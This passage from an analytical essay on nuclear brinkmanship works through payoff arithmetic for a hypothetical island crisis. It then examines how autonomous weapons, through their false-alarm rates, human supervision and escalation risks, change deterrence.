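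The political scientist Robert Powell pressed this point in a 1985 article that Pauly and McDermott discuss. He distinguished two models of nuclear coercion. In the risk model, leaders do not fully control escalation, and each side raises the shared danger until the less determined one gives way. In the punishment model, leaders stay in control and pressure each other by inflicting limited harm and threatening more. Attacks stay limited because neither side would gain by going further.

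Powell thought the punishment model applied once both sides had nuclear forces that could survive an attack. Neither side could then gain by striking first, so all-out war would require someone to act irrationally. He concluded that "there is nothing to be left to chance" because he found such irrationality implausible.

If Powell is right, B need not worry much that A's reckless patrols will lead to all-out war. B should consider whether A is willing to inflict the next limited harm, such as sinking one ship, and which country could endure more such harm. If Schelling is right, B should pay close attention to how well A controls its own forces.

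Pauly and McDermott agree with Powell that somebody must still choose to start a nuclear war and that this choice would be irrational. Unlike him, they think the danger remains, because people under extreme stress do not reliably act rationally. They also replace Schelling's slope with a series of ledges. An accident may drop the climbers onto a lower ledge, bruised but still able to choose between climbing back up and jumping further down. Nobody, including the climbers, can be sure which they will choose.

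They identify three mechanisms that create the danger.

| Mechanism | How the danger arises | Who still chooses | A case at the island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Equipment fails or a manoeuvre goes wrong | Leaders decide how to respond | A patrol boat rams a survey ship in fog |
| Self-control | A leader panics, wants revenge, or misreads a false alarm or the enemy's intentions | The leader, but with poor judgement or bad information | B's president takes the collision for the start of an attack |
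| Control of others | A subordinate acts without orders, or the enemy answers a limited attack with a larger one | Somebody other than the leader who took the risk | A's local commander shells B's port |

Leaders can deliberately increase the risk of accidents by putting more forces on alert, stationing them closer to the enemy, or letting pilots fly dangerously near the other side's aircraft. Schelling called the last of these the purest real example he could think of. But Pauly and McDermott argue that an accident alone does not explain why the adversary should fear nuclear war. Even if a nuclear weapon went off by mistake, a nuclear war would begin only if somebody responded with another.

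This is why Pauly and McDermott give so much weight to self-control. Psychologists have found that anger makes people more willing to take risks and more confident of winning, while fear makes them more pessimistic and cautious. People also get satisfaction from hurting those who have hurt them. A leader whose country has just lost a city might retaliate even though retaliating would save nothing, and other leaders know this. So the desire for revenge can support deterrence before an attack and make a war harder to stop once it has begun. It is less clear how well findings about ordinary people apply to national leaders. Pauly and McDermott think leaders are more prone than most people to narcissism and overconfidence, but they chose their historical cases to illustrate their argument rather than to test it.

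A case from 1757 shows what can happen when a threat relies on weak control of others. The French general Montcalm was besieging the British at Fort William Henry, in what is now New York State. He warned them that once his cannon opened fire, he might not be able to restrain his Indigenous allies. The British held out for another week, then surrendered on his promise of safe passage. His allies had travelled hundreds of miles with no payment except what they could take from the fort. Feeling cheated by the French, they attacked the retreating column. Montcalm's warning had been true, but it had not produced a quick surrender, and his weak control over his allies also left him unable to keep his promise.

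### Does the danger give anyone leverage?

A risk can be real without making the adversary back down. Several scholars raised this problem in the academic forum H-Diplo's August 2023 roundtable on Pauly and McDermott's article.

Marika Landau-Wells points out that brinkmanship depends on what the target believes. The ways A might stumble into war affect B's decision only if B can imagine them too. She also argues that a risk that exists with or without A's threat is irrelevant to coercion. If a faulty computer might launch A's missiles on any day of the year, B can't make itself safer by giving up the island. The risk from Schelling's alert is relevant, because the Soviets could lower it by easing the pressure.

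Joshua Rovner is more doubtful that such threats work at all. He cites the political scientist Robert Jervis's observation that leaders tend to overestimate how united and well controlled their adversaries are. A government that makes this mistake will probably see a collision or an unauthorised shot as deliberate, rather than as a sign that events are getting out of control. Rovner adds that a vague threat can suggest a lack of resolve, because the target might expect a determined government to make a clear one. He finds it hard to identify cases in which targets understood such threats correctly and took them seriously.

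Rovner also sees less danger of escalation than Pauly and McDermott do. In about eight decades of nuclear crises, leaders who were aggressive with conventional weapons have repeatedly drawn back from nuclear ones. President Eisenhower retreated from the policy of massive retaliation soon after proposing it, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev reportedly went pale when he saw estimates of what a nuclear war in Europe would do. Rovner attributes this restraint to simple fear. He suggests that brinkmanship may neither coerce anyone nor cause wars.

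Jacques Hymans, who introduces the roundtable, questions the history behind the theory. Much of the belief that governments can lose control of a crisis comes from one interpretation of July 1914. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argued that Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up trying to keep the peace that summer rather than losing control. Other scholars dispute this reading, but if Trachtenberg is right, a leader chose to let the war happen, even though it is the best-known example of a war that nobody chose.

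Janice Gross Stein wrote in 2023 that Moscow had hinted at nuclear war over Ukraine but had not put its strategic nuclear forces on alert or taken tactical weapons out of storage. She didn't consider this a fair test of Schelling's strategy, because Russia had given up no control. The United States sent Ukraine gradually more powerful weapons and watched how Russia reacted to each. But even before the invasion, the Biden administration had decided not to send American forces, because direct combat with Russia could lead to a world war. That decision is close to what Schelling called an inadvertent threat, a danger that restrains a government without the other side deliberately creating a crisis. The decision is much weaker evidence that Russia could get more by deliberately raising the risk.

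In their reply, Pauly and McDermott accept that the same emotions may limit coercion as well as make it possible, and say the net effect is still unclear. They also admit that there is little evidence, since there have been only about twenty nuclear crises, depending on how one counts, and one nuclear war. Eighty years without another could mean that fear has kept leaders from blundering into one, or that they have been lucky. On the evidence so far, it is easier to believe that shared risk makes governments cautious than that a government can raise that risk at will and win a concession.

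### If a machine replaces the person

Pauly and McDermott claim that somebody must consciously choose nuclear war, unless a doomsday machine has been built in advance. If A gives a machine the final decision, Powell's objection becomes much weaker, because no rational leader is left to stop at the last step. But his objection still stands if a machine handles only the first clash and people decide what follows. For example, a drone that sinks the wrong boat brings both countries closer to nuclear war, but their leaders can still choose to stop.

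A machine with the final decision would not panic, want revenge or worry about its reputation. That would remove much of what Pauly and McDermott consider dangerous. It would also remove one reason for B to be afraid, since B would no longer have to wonder what A's president might do in a rage. But a machine would not fear casualties either. If Rovner is right that fear has kept nuclear crises from escalating, automation would remove that restraint too.

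Automation would also add sensor and software errors. Identical software could make the same mistake on every boat at once, whereas one officer's misjudgement may affect only one boat. Schram lists automated launch decisions among the things that make a conflict more likely to turn nuclear at any given moment.

Whether such errors help A coerce B depends on when they happen. If A's drones are more likely to misfire when B's ships crowd the strait, B can make itself safer by withdrawing. If they are just as likely to attack a ferry by mistake after B's ships have left, B gains nothing by withdrawing and may decide it is safer to destroy the drones.

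Replacing A's officers would also not stop B's leaders from mistaking a malfunction for an order from A's government, or from wanting to avenge their dead sailors. A could insist that no human had meant to attack, but B, like most governments, would probably assume that its rival controlled its own weapons.

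## Working out when a risk deters better than a certainty

When B mistakes a malfunction for an attack, A's threat may lead to war even though B never chose to defy it. In chapter 7 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling works out how large a threat should be when things can go wrong. Someone holding a grenade may then wish it were tear gas, which would do less harm. Schelling suggests making the threat smaller by threatening only a percentage chance that the grenade will go off.

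Applying his calculation to the island requires a number for each outcome. B gets 0 if it holds back, 1 if it takes the island without a war, and −X if there is a war. A gets 1 if it keeps the island in peace, 0 if it loses the island without a war, and −Y if there is a war. The probability that war follows a landing is q, which is 100 per cent for automatic retaliation that never fails and lower for a fractional threat.

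Each state measures outcomes in units of what the island is worth to it, so the calculation doesn't compare A's suffering with B's. If X is 99, B thinks war is 99 times as bad as gaining the island is good.

### The smallest threat that works

If B lands, it gets the island with probability 1 − q and a war with probability q. Its average result is (1 − q) − qX. Holding back gives it 0, so the threat deters B when

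q > 1 / (1 + X).

If X is 99, any risk of war above 1 per cent is enough, and certain war is about a hundred times the risk A needs. An article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, similarly argues that a nuclear war over Taiwan would be so costly that even a low probability of one could restrain Beijing.

The minimum risk is much higher for an adversary who badly wants the prize. If B thinks war is only four times as bad as the island is good, A has to threaten a risk of more than 20 per cent.

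A threat that creates less than the minimum risk leaves A worse off than making no threat. If A creates a 0.5 per cent risk of ruin and X is 99, B lands anyway. A then loses the island and also bears that risk, which adds an expected loss of about half the island's value.

### What failure does to a large threat

Schelling next supposes that the threat fails with some probability P, for reasons unrelated to the size of the threat. A may have misread what B wants, or B may never have received the message. B may have committed to landing before it heard the threat, or may be unable to hold back.

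A keeps the island with probability 1 − P. Otherwise B lands, and A faces the risk of war that it threatened. A's average result is therefore (1 − P) − PqY. Without any threat, B would take the island and A would get 0, so the threat is worth making only if

q < (1 − P) / (PY).

If P is 5 per cent and Y is 99, A's useful range runs from just over 1 per cent to an upper limit of about 19 per cent. A threat of a 2 per cent risk is worth about +0.85 to A, nearly as much as holding the island for sure. A threat of certain retaliation is worth −4.0, so A would do much better to give the island away.

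Certain retaliation is better than no threat only if P is below 1 / (1 + Y), which here is 1 per cent. A would have to be right more than 99 times in 100 about B's wishes, B's understanding of the threat and B's control over its own forces. Even then, a smaller threat does better, because once the risk is large enough to deter B, increasing it only makes failure worse. If P is 0.5 per cent, certain retaliation is worth about +0.50 and a 2 per cent risk of retaliation about +0.99.

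The upper limit falls quickly as failure becomes more likely. It is about 9 per cent when P is 10 per cent, and 4 per cent when P is 20 per cent. When P is slightly above 50 per cent, the upper limit drops below the 1 per cent minimum and A has no threat worth making. This can happen even when P is 5 per cent, if B wants the island badly enough. If war is only four times as bad for B as the island is good, A needs a risk above 20 per cent to deter B, but a risk above 19 per cent is not worth threatening.

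### Accidents while the adversary is obeying

A threat can also be triggered by accident when the adversary complies. Schelling compares this to a guard dog that bites passers-by, and supposes that its readiness to bite them is proportional to its readiness to bite trespassers. Similarly, if war follows a landing with probability q, it starts by accident with probability aq while B holds back, where a measures how prone the arrangement is to accidents.

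Leaving aside the other kinds of failure, A's average result is now (1 − aq) − aqY, and the threat is worth making only if

q < 1 / (a(1 + Y)).

If a is 0.1 and Y is 99, the upper limit is 10 per cent. Certain retaliation would mean a 10 per cent chance of war with a B that never landed, and would be worth −9.0.

The table gives A's average result for several sizes of threat, with X and Y both at 99. The last column combines the two dangers, and its upper limit is about 6.6 per cent.

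| Risk of war after a landing | Threat fails 5% of the time | Accidents only, a = 0.1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2% | +0.85 | +0.80 | +0.66 |
| 5% | +0.70 | +0.50 | +0.23 |
| 10% | +0.46 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 19% | +0.01 | −0.90 | −1.80 |
| 100% | −4.00 | −9.00 | −13.50 |

The accident formula depends heavily on the proportion staying fixed. It would stay fixed if A put a random device between its sensors and its missiles, so that only one alarm in fifty led to a launch, because the device would stop 98 per cent of both false and true alarms. If A creates the risk by sending patrol boats close to B's ships, the proportion may not stay fixed, because the boats may collide about as often whether or not B intends to land. Schelling's formula also leaves out how the risk of an accident affects B, which has less reason to obey if obeying is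 dangerous too.

### A risk that runs by the day

So far q has been the total risk that follows a landing. If A creates that risk day by day, the total depends on how long the crisis lasts. A daily risk of 1 per cent adds up to about 26 per cent over 30 days, just as Kahn's yearly risk did over thirty years. With a 5 per cent failure rate and no accidents, A's upper limit for the total was about 19 per cent, which a daily risk of 1 per cent would exceed on the twenty-second day. To keep the total at 2 per cent over 30 days, A would have to keep the daily risk to about one in 1,500.

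The limit is much tighter if B is already on the island and A wants it to leave, because the risk then has to start before B has had time to obey. When A is deterring a landing, it faces the threatened risk only in the one case in twenty where deterrence fails, whereas to force B off the island it has to run the risk even when the threat works. If B is sure to leave in the end, A gains only if the total risk stays below 1 / (1 + Y), or 1 per cent. Suppose the daily risk is 1 per cent and B leaves after three days. A recovers the island but runs a total risk of about 3 per cent, so its average result is about −2, which is worse than if it had let B stay.

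The Cuban missile crisis suggests how hard it is to keep a real risk within such limits. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, collect participants' estimates of the odds of war. Kennedy put them at 20 per cent on the day the blockade began, and others attribute to him a later estimate of between one in three and even. Daniel Ellsberg, then a junior member of a working group, and his immediate superiors put the chance between one in 1,000 and one in 100, reasoning that Khrushchev would have to back down because the United States had so many more nuclear weapons. Ellsberg later concluded that the higher estimates had been right, since his group had not known how far the leaders were losing control.

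By the formula above, a leader should accept a 20 per cent risk only if war is less than four times as bad as success is good, with both measured from the outcome of giving in. Few people would consider nuclear war so mild. More likely, Kennedy never chose a 20 per cent risk. Dixit and colleagues describe a danger that was growing beyond the control of leaders on both sides, and in their model each side can only decide, day by day, whether to continue. A government trying to set its risk between 1 and 19 per cent would need far better estimates than the Americans had in 1962.

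### When adversaries differ in resolve

Schelling's arithmetic so far divides adversaries into two groups. He compares them to burglars who steal for money, who will certainly stop if the penalty is right, and burglars who steal for fun, who won't stop for any available penalty. But he points out that burglars may instead vary smoothly in how easily they are deterred, so each increase in the chance of being caught and convicted stops a few more.

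If A doesn't know how much risk B will bear, a larger threat can be better than a very small one. Suppose B's breaking point is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 per cent, and there is still a 5 per cent chance that nothing will deter B. A threat of a 2 per cent risk now deters B less than one time in five and is worth about −1.4 to A. A 10 per cent threat deters B whenever B can be deterred, and is worth about +0.46. Certain retaliation is still worth −4.0.

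So doubt about the adversary is a reason for a bigger threat, but not necessarily for a certain one. Certain retaliation is better if B's breaking point could be any risk of war up to 100 per cent and the chance that even certain retaliation would fail to deter B is below 1 per cent. Some of the adversaries A might face would then accept a 90 per cent chance of war for the island, but not certain war. It is hard to think of a government like that when war would mean national ruin.

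Dixit and colleagues also build smooth variation into their model. Each side privately knows how much harm a disaster would do to it, and the other side knows only that the harm lies between zero and a maximum, with every value equally likely. Those who fear disaster most give in first. Anyone who thinks disaster is no worse than losing never gives in, so if losing does 10 units of harm and the maximum harm from disaster is 100, one player in ten will hold out to the end. As the days pass, the daily chance of disaster keeps rising, and each side can infer that an opponent who has not given in is among those who fear disaster less.

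### Chance as a way of dividing a harm

In the simple model, if B lands when there is a 2 per cent risk of war, its average result is −1. B would get the same result if it kept the island and suffered a certain harm worth twice as much as the island. Schelling makes this point with fines, lashes and days in prison. The calculation is the same whether the threat is half the maximum penalty for certain or the whole penalty on the toss of a coin. On this view, chance is simply a way to scale down a threat that is otherwise too big.

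A should therefore look for a smaller harm it can threaten with certainty before it threatens a risk of a large one. Suppose a trade embargo would harm B by twice what the island is worth to B, and harm A by only what the island is worth to A. Threatening the embargo would deter B as well as the 2 per cent risk of war does. With the same 5 per cent failure rate, the embargo threat would be worth +0.90 to A instead of +0.85, and neither side would risk ruin. Lowering the probability of war reduces the expected harm to both sides in the same proportion. As Schelling notes, choosing a smaller harm need not do that, so A can look for one that falls mostly on B.

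A would still have to commit itself to the embargo, because once B has landed, imposing it only makes A poorer. But people more readily believe that a government will accept some lost trade than ruin.

Chance is most useful when the harm can't be inflicted in small amounts. The rowing boat, for example, either tips over or it doesn't. Schelling and Powell disagree partly about whether nuclear war is like this. In Powell's punishment model, governments can inflict nuclear harm a portion at a time, so they have less need of chance. But if a first limited strike would probably lead to full-scale war, a government can't really inflict only a small portion, and it is back to threatening a chance of full-scale war.

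### Whether the more determined side wins

The payoffs also give a measure of how determined each state is. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of a nuclear strike that it would run in order to prevail. If w is what it gains by winning, s what it loses by giving in and d what it loses in a disaster, then resolve is

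R = (w + s) / (w + d).

For A, w is 1, s is 0 and d is 99, so its resolve is 1 per cent. That is the same limit A faced when trying to force B off the island.

Powell compares a crisis to an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk. The state willing to go further wins, but both states run the risk reached when the loser quits. If everyone knows which state has more resolve, meaning that it will accept a greater risk, there is no crisis, because the other state would be running a risk with no chance of winning. Crises happen when each state thinks it may have more resolve. Even then, states should stop well short of their limits. In one of Powell's examples, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 per cent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 per cent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent, because going further would make disaster more likely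 without guaranteeing that the opponent gives in.

In this model, a state will also run more risk if its opponent thinks it is tough, and less if it thinks its opponent is tough. A fairly timid state with a reputation for toughness may therefore outlast a more determined one.

Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, had already called it misleading to describe brinkmanship as a contest of resolve. In Powell's model, two states bargain step by step, each unsure of the other's resolve. The state with greater resolve may lose, and an increase in a state's resolve can make it less likely to prevail and can reduce its expected payoff. Clearing up misperceptions may make a crisis less stable. Giving a potential challenger more to lose from upsetting the status quo may not make a challenge less likely, and severe conflicts of interest produce fewer crises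 than milder ones.

Longer crises can make misperception worse. Powell's *Stability and longer brinkmanship crises* (2009), a chapter first printed in his 1990 book, puts no limit on the number of steps the two states can take towards the brink. The states generally become less likely to escalate as the crisis goes on, and each grows more confident that the other is resolute. If both are irresolute, each becomes increasingly mistaken about the other.

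Kenkel and Schram (2024), in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They study models in which states compete only by raising the risk of war. In all of these models, whatever the exact rules of bargaining, a more resolved state takes greater risks and does better on average. In their illustration, a defender can take a 5 per cent risk of war to keep 40 per cent of the disputed asset, or a 20 per cent risk to keep 75 per cent. If war is worth −2 to the defender, the safer option has the higher expected payoff, 0.28 against 0.20. If the defender is more resolved and war is worth −1, the riskier option has the higher expected payoff, 0.40 against 0.33.

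The two sides disagree partly because they compare different things. Kenkel and Schram compare how the same state would behave if it were better or worse able to bear war, without its adversary knowing which. That comparison doesn't show which of two different states will win, so it is compatible with Powell's finding that the more resolved one may lose. The two sides also define resolve somewhat differently. For Kenkel and Schram it is a state's private payoff from war, whereas Powell's ratio also rises when the prize is larger or giving in is worse for the state. Kenkel and Schram add that their pattern appears in every model in Powell's 1990 book that includes a chance of escalation. The conflict with his 1988 results about a single state's resolve probably also comes at least partly from the difference in definitions.

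Kenkel and Schram's own result can fail once states have to pay for the actions that create the risk, such as an airlift, a blockade or arms for an ally. A state that could bear nuclear war relatively well may also be good at conventional operations. In a second illustration, the more resolved defender can carry out the safer of two operations cheaply, so it chooses that one. For the less resolved defender, the safer operation costs nearly as much as the riskier one, so it chooses the riskier one, which achieves more.

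B therefore can't infer A's resolve from the risks A takes alone. If A's patrol boats keep cutting across the bows of B's ships at night, A may be unusually determined, or it may lack a navy large enough to guard the strait more safely.

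## Deciding which kind of threat an autonomous weapon makes

If A replaces its patrol boats with autonomous drones, B has to work out what kind of danger it now faces. B can't tell how likely a response is just from knowing whether a machine or a person decides. Schelling's roulette box is a machine, but nobody can predict on which day it will go off. A response that people decide on can be nearly certain, since hardly anyone expects a government to ignore a nuclear attack on its own capital. Either a machine or a person can decide, and in each case the response can be certain or doubtful, which gives four possible combinations.

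| Who decides | How likely the response is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Near certain | A government retaliates after a nuclear attack on its capital |
| A person | A matter of chance | A patrol-boat captain with orders to harass B's ships may open fire after a collision |
| A machine | Near certain | Sensors on A's beaches launch missiles as soon as B's troops land |
| A machine | A matter of chance | The roulette box runs with a small daily chance of war |

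Threatening certain ruin through automatic retaliation requires a machine and a near-certain response. Deliberately created risk doesn't require a machine, because the element of chance can come from a nervous captain as easily as from a randomizing device. So when B hears that A's weapons are autonomous, it learns that a machine picks the targets, but not how likely an attack is or what would follow one.

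Sacks (2023), an officer in the US Marine Corps Reserve, sorts the possibilities differently in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*. Sacks imagines an aggressor's crewed ships advancing on a naval blockade of autonomous weapons programmed to attack any foreign craft within a set distance. The framework distinguishes cases by whether the weapons are predictable and whether the defender has convinced the aggressor that they are.

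If the weapons are predictable and the aggressor knows it, the blockade is a tripwire, which Sacks considers the most stable arrangement. If the defender has convinced the aggressor that the weapons are predictable when they are not, the tripwire is a bluff that works only until the aggressor finds out. If the weapons are predictable but the defender tested them in secret, only the aggressor is uncertain. If the weapons are unpredictable and the defender has not persuaded anyone otherwise, neither side knows what the blockade will do, and Sacks calls this brinkmanship.

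The scheme is useful because it shows how a weapon's role can change. More training data may make the weapon more predictable, and a public demonstration may convince an adversary that it is. But brinkmanship in Schelling's sense requires more than mutual ignorance. The owner of the roulette box shows the Soviets that the wheel is spinning and tells them how to stop it. An aggressor that knows almost nothing about a blockade's weapons has no particular reason to think turning back will make it safer.

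### Weapons that work by making an attack fail

Many autonomous weapons don't fit either of Schelling's remedies, because they deter (if they deter at all) by denial. Suppose A's drones would defeat 80 per cent of landings. B would then get the island one time in five, and a landing would be a bad bet if B's losses from a failed attempt were worth more than a quarter as much as the island. If the drones would defeat 95 per cent of landings, losses worth about a twentieth as much as the island would be enough to make it a bad bet. The lost ships and soldiers would probably be worth that much, so A wouldn't need to threaten national ruin.

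One way to tell whether the drones deter B by denial is to ask whether B would land if everyone knew the fighting would not spread beyond the beach. If B would still stay at home, the drones deter it because they would make the landing fail. If B would land, fear of a wider war had been holding it back, and A's threat depends on how such a war might start.

A weapon can also do both jobs. For example, the drones may defeat most landings and still create some danger of escalation. B then has to judge each danger separately, because good evidence that the drones can sink landing craft is not evidence that A would fight a larger war.

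### What the weapon does by itself

B should first find out which steps A has handed over to the weapons. At the island, the drones identify landing craft and attack them, but nothing commits A to doing more.

In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, a Texas National Security Review interview, the political scientist Michael Horowitz separates autonomy in a single mission from autonomy over a campaign. In the first, autonomous aircraft might carry out missions that people have given them, fighting faster than people can but still under supervision. In the second, a regional commander might let an algorithm run a large conflict and choose the targets and the weapons to use against them. Horowitz thinks people worry most about the second, because software would replace a commander's judgement. If A's software could also decide to bomb the port the landing craft sailed from,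 fewer human decisions would stand between a clash on the beach and a war.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) distinguish autonomous weapons from older "automatic" ones, which repeat programmed actions within tight limits. An autonomous weapon operates for longer, in an open and changing environment, against more kinds of target, and might adapt its behaviour. They admit that the boundary is blurred. Some automatic defences, for example, can fire back at the source of an attack, which goes considerably further than shooting down a shell because the source may be a crewed gun on the other side's territory.

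An observer would learn more from reading A's code if the drone followed written rules than if it used machine learning. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) explain in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that older systems follow if-then rules written by people. These systems can be very reliable in predictable settings but often do badly in new ones. Machine-learning systems instead learn patterns from data, and may learn something their designers did not intend.

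### How well it tells defiance from compliance

Schelling's calculation left out the danger to an adversary that obeys. The extension below adds that danger to his payoffs, but the result is not his.

Suppose for now that any response by the weapon means a ruinous war. If B lands, the weapon responds with probability h, its hit rate. If B holds back, the weapon responds with probability f, its false-alarm rate. Landing gives B an average of (1 − h) − hX, where X is again how bad war is for B compared with how good the island is. Holding back gives B an average of −fX. B therefore does better by holding back only if

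h + (h − f)X > 1.

When there are no false alarms, this is the same as the earlier rule that the risk must exceed 1 / (1 + X).

Let X be 99. If h is 5 per cent and f is 1 per cent, the left side is 4.01, so B holds back. If f rises to 4.5 per cent, the left side falls to 0.545, so B lands. The weapon is as dangerous to a landing force as before, but B now averages about −4.5 by holding back and −4.0 by landing. A weapon that is about as likely to attack whatever B does gives B little reason to comply. With these numbers, the hit rate must exceed the false-alarm rate by about one percentage point for B to hold back.

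This is why a threat needs to come with an assurance. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes deterrence, in Schelling's formulation, as a combination of credible threats and assurances. For an autonomous weapon, much of the assurance has to come from a low false-alarm rate.

B has to count the false-alarm risk over the whole time it would spend obeying. Suppose landing would expose B to a single 5 per cent risk of ruin and then end the stand-off, while waiting exposes B to a false-alarm risk of one in 2,000 every day. Over a month, the risk from waiting adds up to about 1.5 per cent, so B should wait. If B expects the stand-off to last more than 102 days, waiting is riskier than landing, and the drones push B to land at once.

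B may have other choices. If f is 4.5 per cent and B could destroy the drones at a 2 per cent risk of ruin, attacking them would give B an average payoff of about −2, which is better than either landing or waiting.

A weapon can have a low false-alarm rate even if it recognises targets poorly. A minefield can't tell a warship from a ferry, but it doesn't harm ships that stay outside it. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes a battlefield test, two years earlier, in which ten autonomous quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. They killed two Russian soldiers. Under those instructions, a retreating soldier in the drones' path was in as much danger as an attacking one. But if the same crude drones were confined to a zone that their owner had announced and marked, the other side could avoid them by staying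 out.

B can change the two rates too. It might disguise its landing craft as fishing boats to lower the hit rate. A could respond by loosening the drones' criteria for identifying landing craft, but this would put real fishing boats at greater risk. Machine-learning systems can also be fooled in subtler ways. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green note that an adversary can use altered data to make a neural network misidentify something with high confidence, and can also tamper with the data used to train it. Sacks expects more military deception for this reason, as each side tries to make the other doubt its own data.

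### Who can switch it off

A person with a stop button makes a difference only if they would press it. Early in the 2003 Iraq War, American Patriot air-defence missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft. Horowitz and colleagues recount that people made the final decision both times, but they believed incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army investigators found that Patriot units had a culture of "trusting the system without question." Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine more than its accuracy justifies.

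B may therefore learn little from an officer's presence about how the drones will behave. Suppose the drones propose an attack in 95 per cent of landings and in 10 per cent of crises in which B holds back. An officer who catches nine mistakes out of ten, and wrongly stops one proper attack in twenty, lowers the attack rates to about 90 per cent and 1 per cent. An officer who approves everything leaves them at 95 per cent and 10 per cent.

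The officer's habits may also change. Horowitz (2026) suggests in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that people often trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and eventually about the right amount. In the interview, Horowitz adds that a study with Lauren Kahn found the most overconfidence among people who knew a little about AI, while those who knew nothing tended to distrust it. A crew that has just finished a short course on its new drones may therefore be a poor safeguard.

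Altmann and Sauer argue that people can supervise fast-moving weapons only if a delay of a few seconds for communication, or a few minutes for thought, would not lose them the fight. If A's drones have to answer an attack within a fraction of a second, the officer has no time to intervene and has already made the important decision by switching them on.

Software makes it especially hard to prove that nobody can stop a weapon. Altmann and Sauer point out that autonomy may be little more than a checkbox on a screen. A remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can look the same from outside, and even if the owner let rivals inspect its code, it could change the setting back within minutes.

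Horowitz and colleagues compare such a government to a driver in a game of chicken, in which two cars speed towards each other and the first driver to swerve loses. The driver tears out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window for the other driver to see. The other driver may therefore still expect a swerve that is no longer possible.

Sacks thinks that a state can show determination by openly switching a weapon to autonomous mode, because people then no longer decide whether to respond if the adversary crosses a line. This may work if the adversary can see the switch and believes that the state can't reverse it. Otherwise the adversary learns only that the state was willing to change the setting once.

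### How a clash could become a wider war

A drone that sinks a landing craft doesn't ruin a country. For B, the risk of a wider war is the chance of a clash multiplied by the chance that the clash escalates.

Suppose again that the drones attack 95 per cent of landings, and that they attack an innocent ship in 10 per cent of the crises in which B holds back. If one clash in twenty leads to a ruinous war, the risk of ruin is 4.75 per cent if B lands and 0.5 per cent if it holds back. If we ignore the landing craft the drones would also sink, the left side of the formula is about 4.3, and the risk of war deters B.

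But people in B may be much angrier about a sunken ferry than about a failed invasion. If two in five attacks on innocent ships led to war, the risk from holding back would rise to 4 per cent. The formula would then give about 0.8, and the risk of war would no longer deter B. A fairly accurate weapon can fail to deter because its false alarms, though much rarer, are more likely to escalate.

Escalation can also start without a malfunction. Horowitz and colleagues call it accidental when a state didn't intend the act, as when a drone mistakes a ferry for a landing craft. They call it inadvertent when a state acts on purpose but doesn't realise that it is crossing the other side's red line. A might switch on all its drones as a precaution, and B might take this for the start of an attack. Better target recognition would help prevent the accident with the ferry but not B's misunderstanding.

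Altmann and Sauer are most concerned about two hostile swarms operating close together. Each side's software would have to react almost instantly to signs of an attack. It might mistake sun glint for a rocket flame, or a sudden turn for an assault, and respond, and the other swarm would then react to that response. Neither side could test how the swarms would interact beforehand, because it could not rehearse with the other side's swarm.

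Altmann and Sauer point to similar accidents in commerce. In 2011 the pricing software of two booksellers on Amazon kept reacting to each other's prices until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. Nobody had bought the book when one of the sellers stepped in. During the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, automatic circuit breakers suspended high-speed trading. Stock market authorities can impose such a pause on everyone, but A and B would have to agree on one. Altmann and Sauer add that this danger arises only when both sides have autonomous weapons. If B's ships have human crews, B's captains may still be able to hold fire and ask what happened.

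Drones also make a weaker tripwire than the American garrison in Europe did. If B destroys a hundred of A's drones, A has lost equipment but no people, and B may reasonably expect A to back down. Sacks warns that governments may also order risky operations more readily when no crews are in danger. Clashes could then become more common, though each would do less to commit the two governments to further fighting.

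Software may also fail to detect that the adversary is giving in. Sacks cites wargames in which autonomous systems were worse than people at interpreting signals and more likely to escalate when a person would have hesitated. If B orders its fleet to turn round in a narrow strait, A's software might classify the manoeuvre as preparation for an attack. The false-alarm rate could then be highest just as B starts to comply.

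### Four weapons

The table applies these questions to four weapons. Only the last describes a particular attack.

| Weapon | What it does by itself | Hits and false alarms | Who can stop it | How it deters, if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's close-in gun | Tracks and shoots at incoming missiles | Reliable within narrow limits | The crew, unless they have set it to fire without them | By making the attack fail |
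| The island drones | Choose and attack landing craft inside the zone | Good against an obvious landing, doubtful against disguised or unusual boats | An officer, if A has kept a working link | Mainly by making the landing fail |
| A learned system untested in crises | Picks targets using patterns from training data | Unknown, even to its owner | Depends on the design | Possibly through shared risk, if complying is clearly safer |
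| The Russian drone at Zaporizhzhia | Chose its exact target near a place that people had selected | No announced line, so no way to comply | Apparently nobody after launch | Not by itself |

With a close-in gun such as the US Navy's Phalanx, a machine decides whether to fire, and the response is almost certain. The gun differs from Kahn's doomsday machine because it destroys a missile already on its way to the ship. Altmann and Sauer note that such weapons fire at objects rather than people, and that their designers leave people out of the decision because there may be no time to react. The gun raises the risk of a wider war mainly if it mistakes something else, such as a crewed aircraft, for a missile.

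The island drones are harder to classify because their behaviour depends on what B sends. They are almost certain to attack fifty landing craft heading for the beach, so they deter an invasion by denial. But if B sends a coastguard cutter to escort fishing boats, perhaps nobody knows what they will do. In a lesser dispute like this, the drones can create a shared risk, because B faces a chance of a clash and a smaller chance that the clash leads to war.

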